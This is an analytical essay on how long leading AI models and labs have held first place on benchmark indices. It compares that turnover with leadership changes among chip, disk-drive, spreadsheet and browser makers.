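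Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a fixed set of tests itself and averages the results into an index scored out of 100. The tests include long office tasks as well as exam questions. A model can have several scores because it can be run at different effort settings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65 at its second-highest setting and Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 at its highest. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. A later comparison put Fable 5.1 at 53, most likely because Artificial Analysis had switched to a harder version in October.

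Epoch AI's index has the most complete published history, so it is the best of the three for measuring reigns.

### Turnover among models and labs

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026, Epoch AI had counted 17 leaders since GPT-4. The longest of those leads was o1's 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

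In about half of the 17 lead changes reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a lab replaced its own model. The table groups consecutive leading models from the same lab, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Lab | Models in first place | Start of reign | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
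| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
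| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | at least 84 |

First place passed to a new model 17 times after GPT-4, but to a different lab only nine times. (The scores Epoch AI published in June show 16 new leaders and eight changes of lab, because GPT-5.5 Pro was still narrowly ahead of Fable 5.) Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model stayed in first place for an average of 52 days, and a lab for 104.

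OpenAI held first place for 80% of that time. Between the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the launch of Fable 5 ten months later, six OpenAI models took the lead, and OpenAI was out of first place only for the 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro launched.

An 80% share would not be surprising even between equals if gaps built up at random. In a long coin-toss race, there is a 59% chance that one of two equal rivals leads more than 80% of the time. If each of the 17 new leading models counts as a round in such a race, the lead would be expected to change only about once, but it actually changed nine times.

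The staggered-release model, in which equally good labs overtake each other with each release, predicts about 11 changes in 17 if there are three labs, which is fairly close. But it also predicts that each lab would produce about a third of the new leaders, and OpenAI produced 12 of the 17. The chance that one of three equal labs would produce 12 or more is about 0.6%.

The record looks more like a close race in which one lab produces the top model more often. Before Fable 5, a rival took first place four times, and each time OpenAI produced the next leader. If the same 18 leaders, including GPT-4, had appeared in random order, first place would have changed labs about eight times. OpenAI was therefore no more likely to produce the next leader when it was already ahead, which suggests a steady advantage rather than entrenchment.

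Part of that advantage could come from OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing power on each answer. Excluding them doesn't change any of the lab reigns, although Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would have come within 0.2 points of first place in July 2025. Anthropic may also have had other priorities. SemiAnalysis notes that while OpenAI and Google competed for the top scores on reasoning tests, Anthropic focused on improving Claude's programming.

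### Narrow margins

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. These increases are often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, as with the most recent leaders.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
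| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Every interval in the table overlaps with the one above it. In the full record, only o1-mini and o1 had intervals entirely above the previous leader's. Many of the changes in leader are therefore uncertain, although overlap doesn't prove that two models were equally good.

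If a model takes first place only when its whole interval is above the current leader's, the lead changes six times after GPT-4 instead of 17, and passes to a different lab only twice. OpenAI leads from March 2023 until Google releases Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google then leads for 107 days, until OpenAI regains first place with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI still leads in September 2026. This rule favors the current leader, so it probably understates turnover as much as Epoch AI's rule overstates it. Under either rule, OpenAI leads for most of the period.

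Small score revisions can also change which model counts as the recent leader. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in the scores from Epoch AI's own study of reigns, but Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 in the September scores. If GPT-5.5 Pro had kept the lead, OpenAI's reign would have lasted at least 264 days by September, instead of ending after 180.

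### The leaders in late 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that month. Rankings differed on which was better, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the marketing-software company Improvado. The two tied on Artificial Analysis' index. Fable 5.1 was first in Arena's ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), but its lead was within the margin of error. Astra was ahead on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic's lead there lasted about three to four months.

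By mid-November, all three labs had newer models. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, but cost about 17% less per task. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same.

### Reigns and release dates

Leading labs now release models about four times as often as they did in GPT-4's time. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three periods and puts the average time between major releases at 213 days in the first, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 came out at a similar pace, every 56 days on average.

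The next table combines SemiAnalysis' averages with the changes of leading lab on Epoch AI's index.

| Period | Average time between releases | Changes of leading lab | Changes per year | Changes per release interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – September 2024 | 213 days | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 – November 2025 | 120 days | 4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| November 2025 – September 2026 | 51 days | 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

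The number of changes in first place per year shows no clear trend, even though releases became four times as frequent. Per release interval, the leading lab became about a third as likely to lose first place. OpenAI's lead from December 2025 lasted half as many days as GPT-4's, but 3.5 average release intervals compared with 1.7 for GPT-4.

Individual models lead for less time than before. The first eight leading models after GPT-4 averaged 58 days each at the top, and the next eight averaged 46. The time a single lab stays in the lead has not shortened, averaging 98 days for the first four stretches after GPT-4 and 110 for the next four. Faster releases have therefore mostly led labs to replace their own models sooner.

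The fall in changes per release interval could indicate entrenchment, but the evidence is weak. If the chance of a change per interval had stayed the same, two or fewer of the nine changes would still occur in the last period about 12% of the time. SemiAnalysis defined the periods, and different dates would give somewhat different rates.

Smaller steps between releases could also explain some of the fall. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose by about 6 points a year among models without special training in reasoning, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. At those rates, the top score rose by about 3.5 points in an average release interval in the first period, 4.6 in the second and 2 in the third. A follower that splits the same work into smaller releases is less likely to take first place with any one of them.

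The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out. Either way, progress on the index has accelerated much less than the pace of model releases, so counting releases exaggerates how much more the labs now achieve in a year.

### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

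Open-weight models have been taking less time to catch up with older closed ones. For each period, SemiAnalysis chose four tests, scaled the scores so that the best on each was 100, and averaged them. It then measured how long open models took to match the period's first important closed model.

In the first period, no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, about half as long as in the first period. In the third, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

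Open models did not get closer when the gap is measured in releases, because the leading labs' releases sped up more than open developers did. The 8.5-month gap in the second period equaled 2.2 average release intervals, while the gaps of 4.8 and 6 months in the third equaled 2.9 and 3.6.

Matching the first model of a period is also much easier than matching the current leader. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, it was 7.6 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points.

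The table shows the position of six open-weight Chinese models on the day each came out, based on Epoch AI's September scores. Each was the highest-scoring Chinese model at its release. The lag is the time from when an American model first beat the Chinese model's score to the Chinese model's release.

| Model | Release | Points behind the leader | Lag in months | American leaders already above it |
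|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3 |

From November 2025 to April 2026, the lag fell from 6.7 months to 5.0 while the gap in points nearly doubled. The leaders were improving faster, so a shorter lag corresponded to a larger gap in points.

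The lag also grows between Chinese releases. On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on the index and Fable 5 the best American one, so the gap remained 5.2 points, but the lag had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore look better for China than one made just before the next.

Kimi K3's interval ends at 159.7 and Fable 5's begins at 159.3, so they barely overlap, and the difference between the two models is clearer than most changes at the top. But Kimi K3 came out ahead of Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' tests, which would mean no lag. SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, which they attributed partly to better software around the model and partly to the limits of the tests. Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, without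 making the model much more useful.

Open-weight and Chinese models overlap, but not completely. The best Chinese model in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was available only through Alibaba's service and scored 2.6 points higher than the best open-weight model. American developers also publish open-weight models, but these have usually scored lower than the best Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 143, about 14 points below Kimi K3.

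### Why the record is incomplete

Companies can influence their ranking by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, and luck typically moved each rating by 8 points, the highest rating would have been about 16 points too high on average. That is enough to change which model ranks first when voters like the top models about equally.

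Old tests also stop distinguishing between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so a much better model could barely improve on any of them. In Epoch AI's formula, rising from 98% to 99% takes about as much extra capability as rising from 50% to 67%. A one-point gap can therefore reflect a much larger difference in capability near the top of a test than in the middle.

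According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks reach this stage within one to three years, and those whose scores rise steeply with capability tend to reach it soonest. Epoch AI can add harder tests, but few models have results on them at first. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 5.9 points wide for GPT-5.5 Pro. The top of the index, which determines first place, is therefore less certain than the middle.

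Even a precise gap in points would be hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on how statisticians built the scale. A 5-point gap in 2026 may not mean the same difference in ability as a 5-point gap in 2024. The essay also says that developers and testers choose benchmarks partly in response to what models can already do, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the measurements. These problems affect gaps more than reigns, which depend only on the order of the models.

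Public rankings also leave out models that labs have trained but not yet released. SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Anthropic's Mythos probably finished in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the company released Fable 5. A lab could therefore lose its lead in unreleased models while its released model still ranked first.

The index covers only models released since the start of 2023. The leading lab changed nine times in three and a half years, an average of 2.6 times a year, but with so few changes the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one to five a year. Two or three more years of releases would make it much clearer whether each release has really become less likely to displace the leading lab.

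## Chip and disk-drive makers

The AI record covers less than four years, but makers of chips and disk drives have been releasing new generations of products for more than half a century. Many leaders in these industries lost first place, some to a rival that made the same kind of product better or sooner, and others when the whole design changed. The difference matters because faster iteration does not necessarily make such design changes more frequent.

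### Graphics chips

Nvidia is the best example of a company that used a fast release cycle to become the market leader. In the late 1990s, dozens of companies made 3D graphics chips for personal computers, and a new chip typically took about 18 months to develop. Game players favored 3dfx, whose first Voodoo chips appeared in 1996. Nvidia set up three development teams with staggered schedules. Each team still needed about 18 months, but one of them finished a chip every six months. Nvidia released the RIVA 128 in 1997, the RIVA TNT in 1998, the TNT2 and GeForce 256 in 1999, and the GeForce2 in spring 2000.

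Staggered teams help even a company that is no better than its rivals at designing chips. If a company releases a new product every 18 months, its current product is nine months old on average. With a release every six months, the average age is three months. If the technology doubles in speed every year, the product on the 18-month schedule is about 29% slower on average.

3dfx could not keep up with Nvidia. Its Voodoo 5 cards reached shops in mid-2000, well after Nvidia's GeForce 256, and in December Nvidia agreed to buy its main assets. 3dfx lost mostly to routine iteration, but it also hurt itself by buying a maker of graphics cards in 1999 and beginning to sell its own cards, which turned the other card makers from customers into competitors.

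The fast cycle did not keep Nvidia in first place for long. In August 2002 a Canadian rival, ATI, released the Radeon 9700, which was clearly faster than Nvidia's best card, and Nvidia's response was late and disappointing. Most of the other makers had left the market by then, but Nvidia and ATI traded the performance lead several times afterward.

Nvidia now dominates a different market, AI accelerators, which are the chips that train and run AI models. Most estimates for 2025 gave it at least 80% of sales, although its share is lower if you count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. A yearly release cycle can't explain how Nvidia gained this lead, because it was already far ahead when it announced one in 2024. Its main data-center designs appeared in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Blackwell Ultra followed in 2025, and Nvidia scheduled the next design, Rubin, for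 2026.

CUDA is a better explanation. Nvidia introduced this software in 2006 to let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations, and AI researchers have since written a huge amount of code for it. The code also runs on newer Nvidia chips, which gives each generation an advantage over equally fast rival hardware. Customers who can write their own low-level software depend less on CUDA, and Nvidia has faced its strongest competition among them. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015, and Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them.

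Nvidia also has supply contracts that reserve much of the fast memory and advanced packaging AI accelerators need, so a rival could design an equally good chip and still be unable to make enough. A yearly cycle probably strengthens both advantages, because a rival that takes two years to match Nvidia's current chip will then face one two generations newer. But Nvidia lost first place within a few years when it relied mainly on fast releases.

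### Intel and AMD

Processors for personal computers improved about as quickly as graphics chips, yet AMD, the smaller company, stayed close to Intel, the leader, for years. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the two companies from 1993 to 2004, when they sold about 95% of these processors. They released new products nearly every quarter, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters.

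Intel's processors were at least as good as AMD's in 83% of quarters and about 26% better on average, a lead of about seven months at that pace. AMD caught up in mid-2000 with its Athlon processor and was sometimes ahead, although it spent only about a quarter as much on R&D as Intel. But AMD's share of sales never rose above 22% while its product was faster, and Goettler and Gordon estimate that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally good one from AMD.

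A model of competition between Intel and AMD explains AMD's technical success mainly by copying, since the two companies licensed each other's technology extensively. In the model, each company sets its price and research budget every three months, and a successful project improves its processor by 20%. The chance of success is ax/(1 + ax), where x is spending and a is its effectiveness. For a follower k steps behind, a is about 3.9√k times as large as it would be at the front. If the leader spends enough for a 50% chance of success, a follower one step behind gets almost the same chance for a quarter of the money. The model also requires AMD's research to be nearly twice as effective as Intel's before any copying.

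Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to the actual prices, market shares and rates of improvement, then simulated other versions of the industry.

| Simulated industry | Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 |
| Intel and an identical rival | 50.1% | $147 |
| Intel and an identical rival, without copying | 43.8% | $158 |

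Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster without AMD. Because processors don't wear out, even a monopolist had to offer something better to sell to existing owners, who replaced theirs only every 3.3 years on average. Intel would also have charged higher prices, making each improvement more profitable. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year.

The two simulations with an identical rival are the most useful for judging entrenchment. When companies can copy, they are usually level or one step apart, and they take turns in first place. When they can't, they compete hard at the start, but a company stops investing once it falls seven steps behind, which is a little over three years of progress at the pace of the 1990s. Being ahead is worth $75 billion more than being behind if companies can copy, and over $300 billion more if they can't.

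In this model, easy copying makes leads brief even when products improve very quickly. Every version of the model has quarterly rounds, so it does not test the effect of shorter cycles. Goettler and Gordon say that changing the length of a round would be interesting but difficult to do without changing other things.

Intel may also have protected its market share in ways that had little to do with its products. Lee, Pechy and Sovinsky examined Intel's marketing payments to Dell from 2002 to 2005 and found signs that Intel had sacrificed short-term profit to weaken its competitor AMD. In 2009, Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had rewarded computer makers for buying only from Intel.

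### How Intel lost its manufacturing lead

Intel had long been ahead in manufacturing as well as design. About every two years it introduced a new production process that fitted more transistors into the same area, and in 2014 it reached the generation it called 14 nanometers. It expected the next one, 10 nanometers, by about 2016 but did not ship it in large volumes until 2019. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies, had started volume production of a comparable process in 2018. AMD had given up its own factories in 2009, so it could order from TSMC, and in 2019 it launched processors made with TSMC's new process.

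TSMC appears to have beaten Intel through routine iteration. Intel had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation, rather than the usual two times, and the process produced too many faulty chips. New extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would later make such fine patterns easier to print, but TSMC's first 7-nanometer process did not use them either. TSMC had taken smaller and more frequent steps, introducing new processes in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Its smartphone customers also placed large orders for each new process, which gave it plenty of practice.

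Faster iteration helped TSMC overtake Intel, which had attempted too much at once. TSMC has stayed ahead since. It adopted EUV lithography in 2019, about four years before Intel, and earned roughly 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. A new leader can thus become hard to dislodge even if it displaced one that had seemed just as secure.

### Memory chips

Up to 90% of a new generation of memory chips can be faulty at first, and experience can bring this below 10%. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how much of that experience stays inside the company that gains it. They used quarterly shipments of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992.

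A company's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. It learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made, whether the rival was at home or abroad. But its rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so their output contributed more to its experience than its own output did.

Suppose one company has made 20% of the world's chips of a given generation and another has made 10%. If each learns 0.3 times as much from a rival's chip as from its own, their experience is 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 and 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37, respectively. The larger company's costs are about 5% lower than the smaller company's, compared with 20% lower if each learned only from its own chips.

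Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips made an economically important difference to the next in only two of the seven cases they tested. Seven companies entered the market and five left when the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips. Since generations lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gain from government support for a country's chipmakers might be brief.

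Shorter generations would make this kind of lead more valuable while it lasts, but it would end sooner. Suppose a company starts production six months before an equal rival and neither learns from the other. Its costs are about 4% lower than the rival's at the end of a four-year generation, but about 9% lower at the end of a two-year generation, because six months is a larger share of the production time. Both companies then start from scratch with the next generation. If the head start also halves to three months, the advantage at the end of two years is again only about 4%.

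Makers of some chips keep more of their experience between generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely in EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that chipmakers learn through deliberate work on faults, not just by producing more, and that they lose some of this knowledge when they transfer a new process from the site where they developed it. More frequent process changes would cause more of these losses. This would favor companies that are good at transfers, and the leader might well be one of them.

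Samsung's record in DRAM shows that a company can still lead for decades. It led from 1992 until the first quarter of 2025, when its South Korean rival SK Hynix took 36% of DRAM revenue to Samsung's 34%. SK Hynix moved ahead mainly because of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor. It had developed a better way to bond and cool the stacks, and it became Nvidia's main supplier while Samsung struggled to pass Nvidia's tests. The method had changed only partly, since the stacked chips were still DRAM, but Samsung's much greater experience with ordinary memory was not enough to keep it in first place. Samsung regained the lead in the fourth quarter of 2025, when prices for ordinary memory were rising sharply.

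The number of DRAM makers has also changed a great deal. *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2009) found that the number rose and then fell over successive chip generations. Only three large makers remain outside China: Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. The leader can therefore change even in a market that has become very hard to enter.

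### Lithography machines

Lithography machines project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, and every important change in their design produced a new leader. Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) gives the shares of sales for each type of machine from 1962 to 1986.

| Type of machine | Leading maker | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% |
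| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% |

Between these changes, the machines improved steadily without such upheavals. Some of the new designs differed little from the old ones. A contact aligner presses the pattern against the wafer, while a proximity aligner leaves a tiny gap between them, which causes less damage. Both use much the same parts, but the gap makes the accuracy of one part depend more on the others. Kasper, an established maker of contact aligners, blamed its customers' mistakes when its own proximity aligner performed poorly. Its engineers examined Canon's successful machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

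Established makers usually invested in the next design. Henderson's *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (1993) tested whether they failed because they had less to gain or because they were worse at the work. They spent more than newcomers on gradual improvements, as economic theory predicts, and their research on radical designs was much less productive. *The Other Disruption* (2017) notes that prices stayed stable through all four changes, so low prices did not cause their defeat.

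Experience with the old design thus seems to have misled the leaders about the new one. Faster routine iteration would have given them more of that experience, which might have protected them until the design changed and then made them easier to beat. The Dutch company ASML similarly overtook Nikon in the early 2000s. ASML is now the only maker of EUV machines, so the latest change of method has produced the most secure leader so far.

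### Disk drives

Disk drives have the most complete record of this kind. Christensen chose them for *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) after a friend pointed out that geneticists study fruit flies because their generations are so short. Between 1956 and 1998, 171 companies worldwide made disk drives, and 157 of them left the business. The amount of data that fitted on a square inch of disk grew by about 30% a year until 1991 and 60% a year from 1992 to 1997. The first company to offer a new capacity usually had only a slim lead before others matched it.

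Christensen found that established disk-drive makers generally led routine improvements, even difficult ones, but often failed when a smaller disk opened a new market. The main disk diameters were 14, 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one, and the rest did so about two years after the newcomers. The smaller drives held less data, so the leaders' best customers, makers of large computers, did not want them at first. By the time the smaller drives were good enough for those customers, newcomers had years of experience with them. Christensen called this process disruption.

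A simpler reason for the established companies to wait may have been that their new drives would take sales from their old ones. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, both of which went into desktop computers. Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then inferred what it cost companies to adopt the new size from when each of them did so. He could then simulate what they would have done if they had ignored the lost sales of old drives. An earlier draft (Igami, 2013) describes the method.

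This loss of old sales, the replacement effect, explained at least 57% of the gap between established companies and newcomers. The established companies could adopt the new size more cheaply than newcomers and had a strong incentive to act early to discourage rivals. Many were therefore able to change but had profits to protect, whereas the lithography leaders tried to change but did it badly. Faster iteration can weaken the replacement effect, so it should shorten the disk-drive makers' delay, but it would help a company like Kasper less, because Kasper had misunderstood the new design.

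Several critics think Christensen exaggerated how often leaders fall in this way. The historian Jill Lepore argued in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that he had judged success over too short a period. A company can lose first place in a new product and later regain it. Seagate was late with 3.5-inch drives but remained one of the largest makers, while many of the newcomers he had praised soon disappeared. Seagate bought the most successful of them, Conner Peripherals, in 1996.

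For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 examples from two of Christensen's books. The experts agreed that the established companies had floundered in 62% of the cases. But only seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory: the companies were steadily improving their products, had gone beyond what customers needed, could have responded to the newcomer, and floundered because they didn't. In 39% of cases, the experts doubted that the companies could have responded. Christensen chose these examples to illustrate his theory, so the share of cases that fit it is probably lower in industry as a whole. Christensen and several co-authors (2018) later maintained that people still widely misunderstood the theory's main ideas.

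The theory also led to a wrong prediction in the disk-drive industry, where it was developed. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that companies that ignored 1.8-inch drives would repeat the old mistake. An executive at Conner publicly disagreed, and he was right. The 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes survived, and nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more. A small new product can replace a larger one only if it improves quickly enough to satisfy the larger one's customers, and the established product keeps improving too.

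Competition made some disk-drive makers stronger. Other things being equal, a small company that had faced ten rivals a year for six years was about half as likely to fail in the following year as one that had faced none. The surviving small companies were also the most dangerous rivals for everyone else, which offset some or all of that benefit. Large companies were better at keeping up with new capacities, but having faced more competition did not clearly improve their chances of survival. A leader's size may therefore protect it in the short run but deprive it of practice it will need later.

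The number of disk-drive makers fell as improvement accelerated, from 86 in 1985 to 72 in 1990 and 20 in 1998. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that a dozen global makers then merged into three within twenty years. Those three, Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba, had all been making disk drives since the 1980s or earlier. Changes in disk diameter had brought in many newcomers, but the diameters had stopped changing by then. Companies still competed on capacity and cost, where large companies had always done well.

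## Software markets and AI services

A software company with a better product can supply all its new customers at once, because another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a chipmaker may need years to build enough factories to meet demand. Even so, the market leader in software usually changes less often than the technical leader, because customers have reasons to stay with a product that a rival has matched or passed.

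### Why customers stay

A switching cost is what a customer spends or gives up to change products. Suppose an accountant would need $300 worth of time to rebuild her spreadsheets in a rival program that is worth $40 a month more to her. She should switch if the rival will stay ahead for a year, because she would gain $480, but not if her old program will catch up after three months, because she would gain only $120. When products overtake each other faster, customers gain less from each switch, which can protect the market leader.

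A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose the accountant gains $1 a month for every 1% of her colleagues who can open her files, and a new program is worth $20 a month more to her in other ways. If 20% of her colleagues use the new program and the rest use the old one, the new one is worth $40 a month to her and the old one $80. Once 40% have switched, the two are worth the same to her, and every further switch makes the new program more attractive to those who remain, which economists call tipping. If the new program were $40 better, the tipping point would be 30%, so one large improvement may win a market that several small ones would not if competitors quickly matched each of them.

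A default is the product people get unless they choose another. Suppose two search engines are equally good and 70% of people never change the setting. The default gets those people plus half of the others, or 85%. Even if the rival improves so much that everyone who makes a choice picks the rival, the default keeps 70%.

Economists disagree about how often these forces keep an inferior product in first place. Their best-known dispute, described in Reason, is about the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that the Dvorak layout was better but people didn't learn it because QWERTY was everywhere. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis published a rebuttal in 1990 and later examined software markets for the same kind of lock-in.

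### Spreadsheets and word processors

In *Major Markets*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1999) compared magazine reviews of spreadsheets with their market shares. Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 at about twice the price of VisiCalc, the first market leader. Reviewers immediately called Lotus better, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. It then led for almost a decade, although PC Magazine thought SuperCalc 4 deserved to replace it.

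Microsoft released Excel for the PC in late 1987. Over ten years of comparative reviews, Excel won most often and Lotus 1-2-3 won only once. Even so, Excel took about five years to overtake 1-2-3. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that customers were used to programs leapfrogging each other, so they waited for Lotus to catch up and gave up only after two disappointing versions. Many businesses also relied on macros, small programs inside their spreadsheets that might not run in a rival product. Lotus sued several companies that copied its macro system and forced one, Borland, to remove the feature, though Borland later won on appeal.

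Excel's market share rose fairly steadily, whereas tipping would have made it speed up after a certain point, so network effects were either weak or more complicated than the simple theory assumes. Word processors had a similar history. WordPerfect led on DOS, the text-based system that most PCs used in the 1980s, but its Windows version was late and unreliable, and Microsoft Word overtook it in the early 1990s.

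Liebowitz and Margolis call this pattern serial monopoly, in which one product has most of the market until a better one replaces it. According to a review on the Independent Institute's website, they found that Microsoft won in spreadsheets, word processors and browsers when its products were better, and lost in financial software, online services and palm-sized computers when they were not.

One objection is that 1-2-3 and WordPerfect both lost when PCs moved from DOS to Windows, which Microsoft owned. Excel was also part of the first office suite, so some customers got it along with Word. In the article *Winners, losers, and Microsoft*, Blackstone examines Microsoft's bundling and its contracts with computer makers, and disputes the claim that it broke no antitrust law. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Excel was also the dominant spreadsheet on the Macintosh, whose operating system Microsoft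 did not control. Excel's success there is good evidence that quality mattered, but without Windows it might have taken much longer to win on PCs.

Serial monopoly also describes the years since their book less well. Excel and Word have led paid office software for more than thirty years, despite many new versions and free competition from Google. Earlier leaders lost their position after falling clearly behind for several years, and a leader that keeps up with its rivals may never give customers enough reason to leave.

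### Browsers

Web browsers have had three leaders, with very different release cycles.

| Leader | Period in first place | Time between major versions |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape Navigator | mid-1990s to 1998 | 5 to 15 months |
| Internet Explorer | 1998 to 2012 | 1 to 5 years |
| Chrome | since 2012 | 6 weeks, later 4 |

Netscape had more than 80% of browser use in January 1996. By November 1997, its share had fallen to 55% and Internet Explorer's had risen from about 5% to 36%, according to estimates that Microsoft used and a trial judge later quoted. Internet Explorer reached roughly 95% in the early 2000s.

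Internet Explorer had improved quickly, but Microsoft also included it with Windows and paid for other distribution. At the end of 1997, Internet Explorer made up 94% of the browsers shipped by internet providers that had agreed to make it their default, and 14% of those shipped by other providers. Some of that difference may have existed before the agreements, because providers that liked Internet Explorer were more likely to sign. But the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin found that distribution with new computers affected browser shares more than technical progress did. In 2001, too late to help Netscape, an appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by restricting how Netscape could reach users.

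Microsoft waited five years between Internet Explorer 6 and 7, which gave rivals time to build a clearly better browser. Firefox had almost a third of the market by 2010. Google launched Chrome in 2008 and in 2010 began releasing a new version every six weeks. Chrome became the most used browser in May 2012 by StatCounter's count of page views, but not until 2016 by Net Applications' count of visitors.

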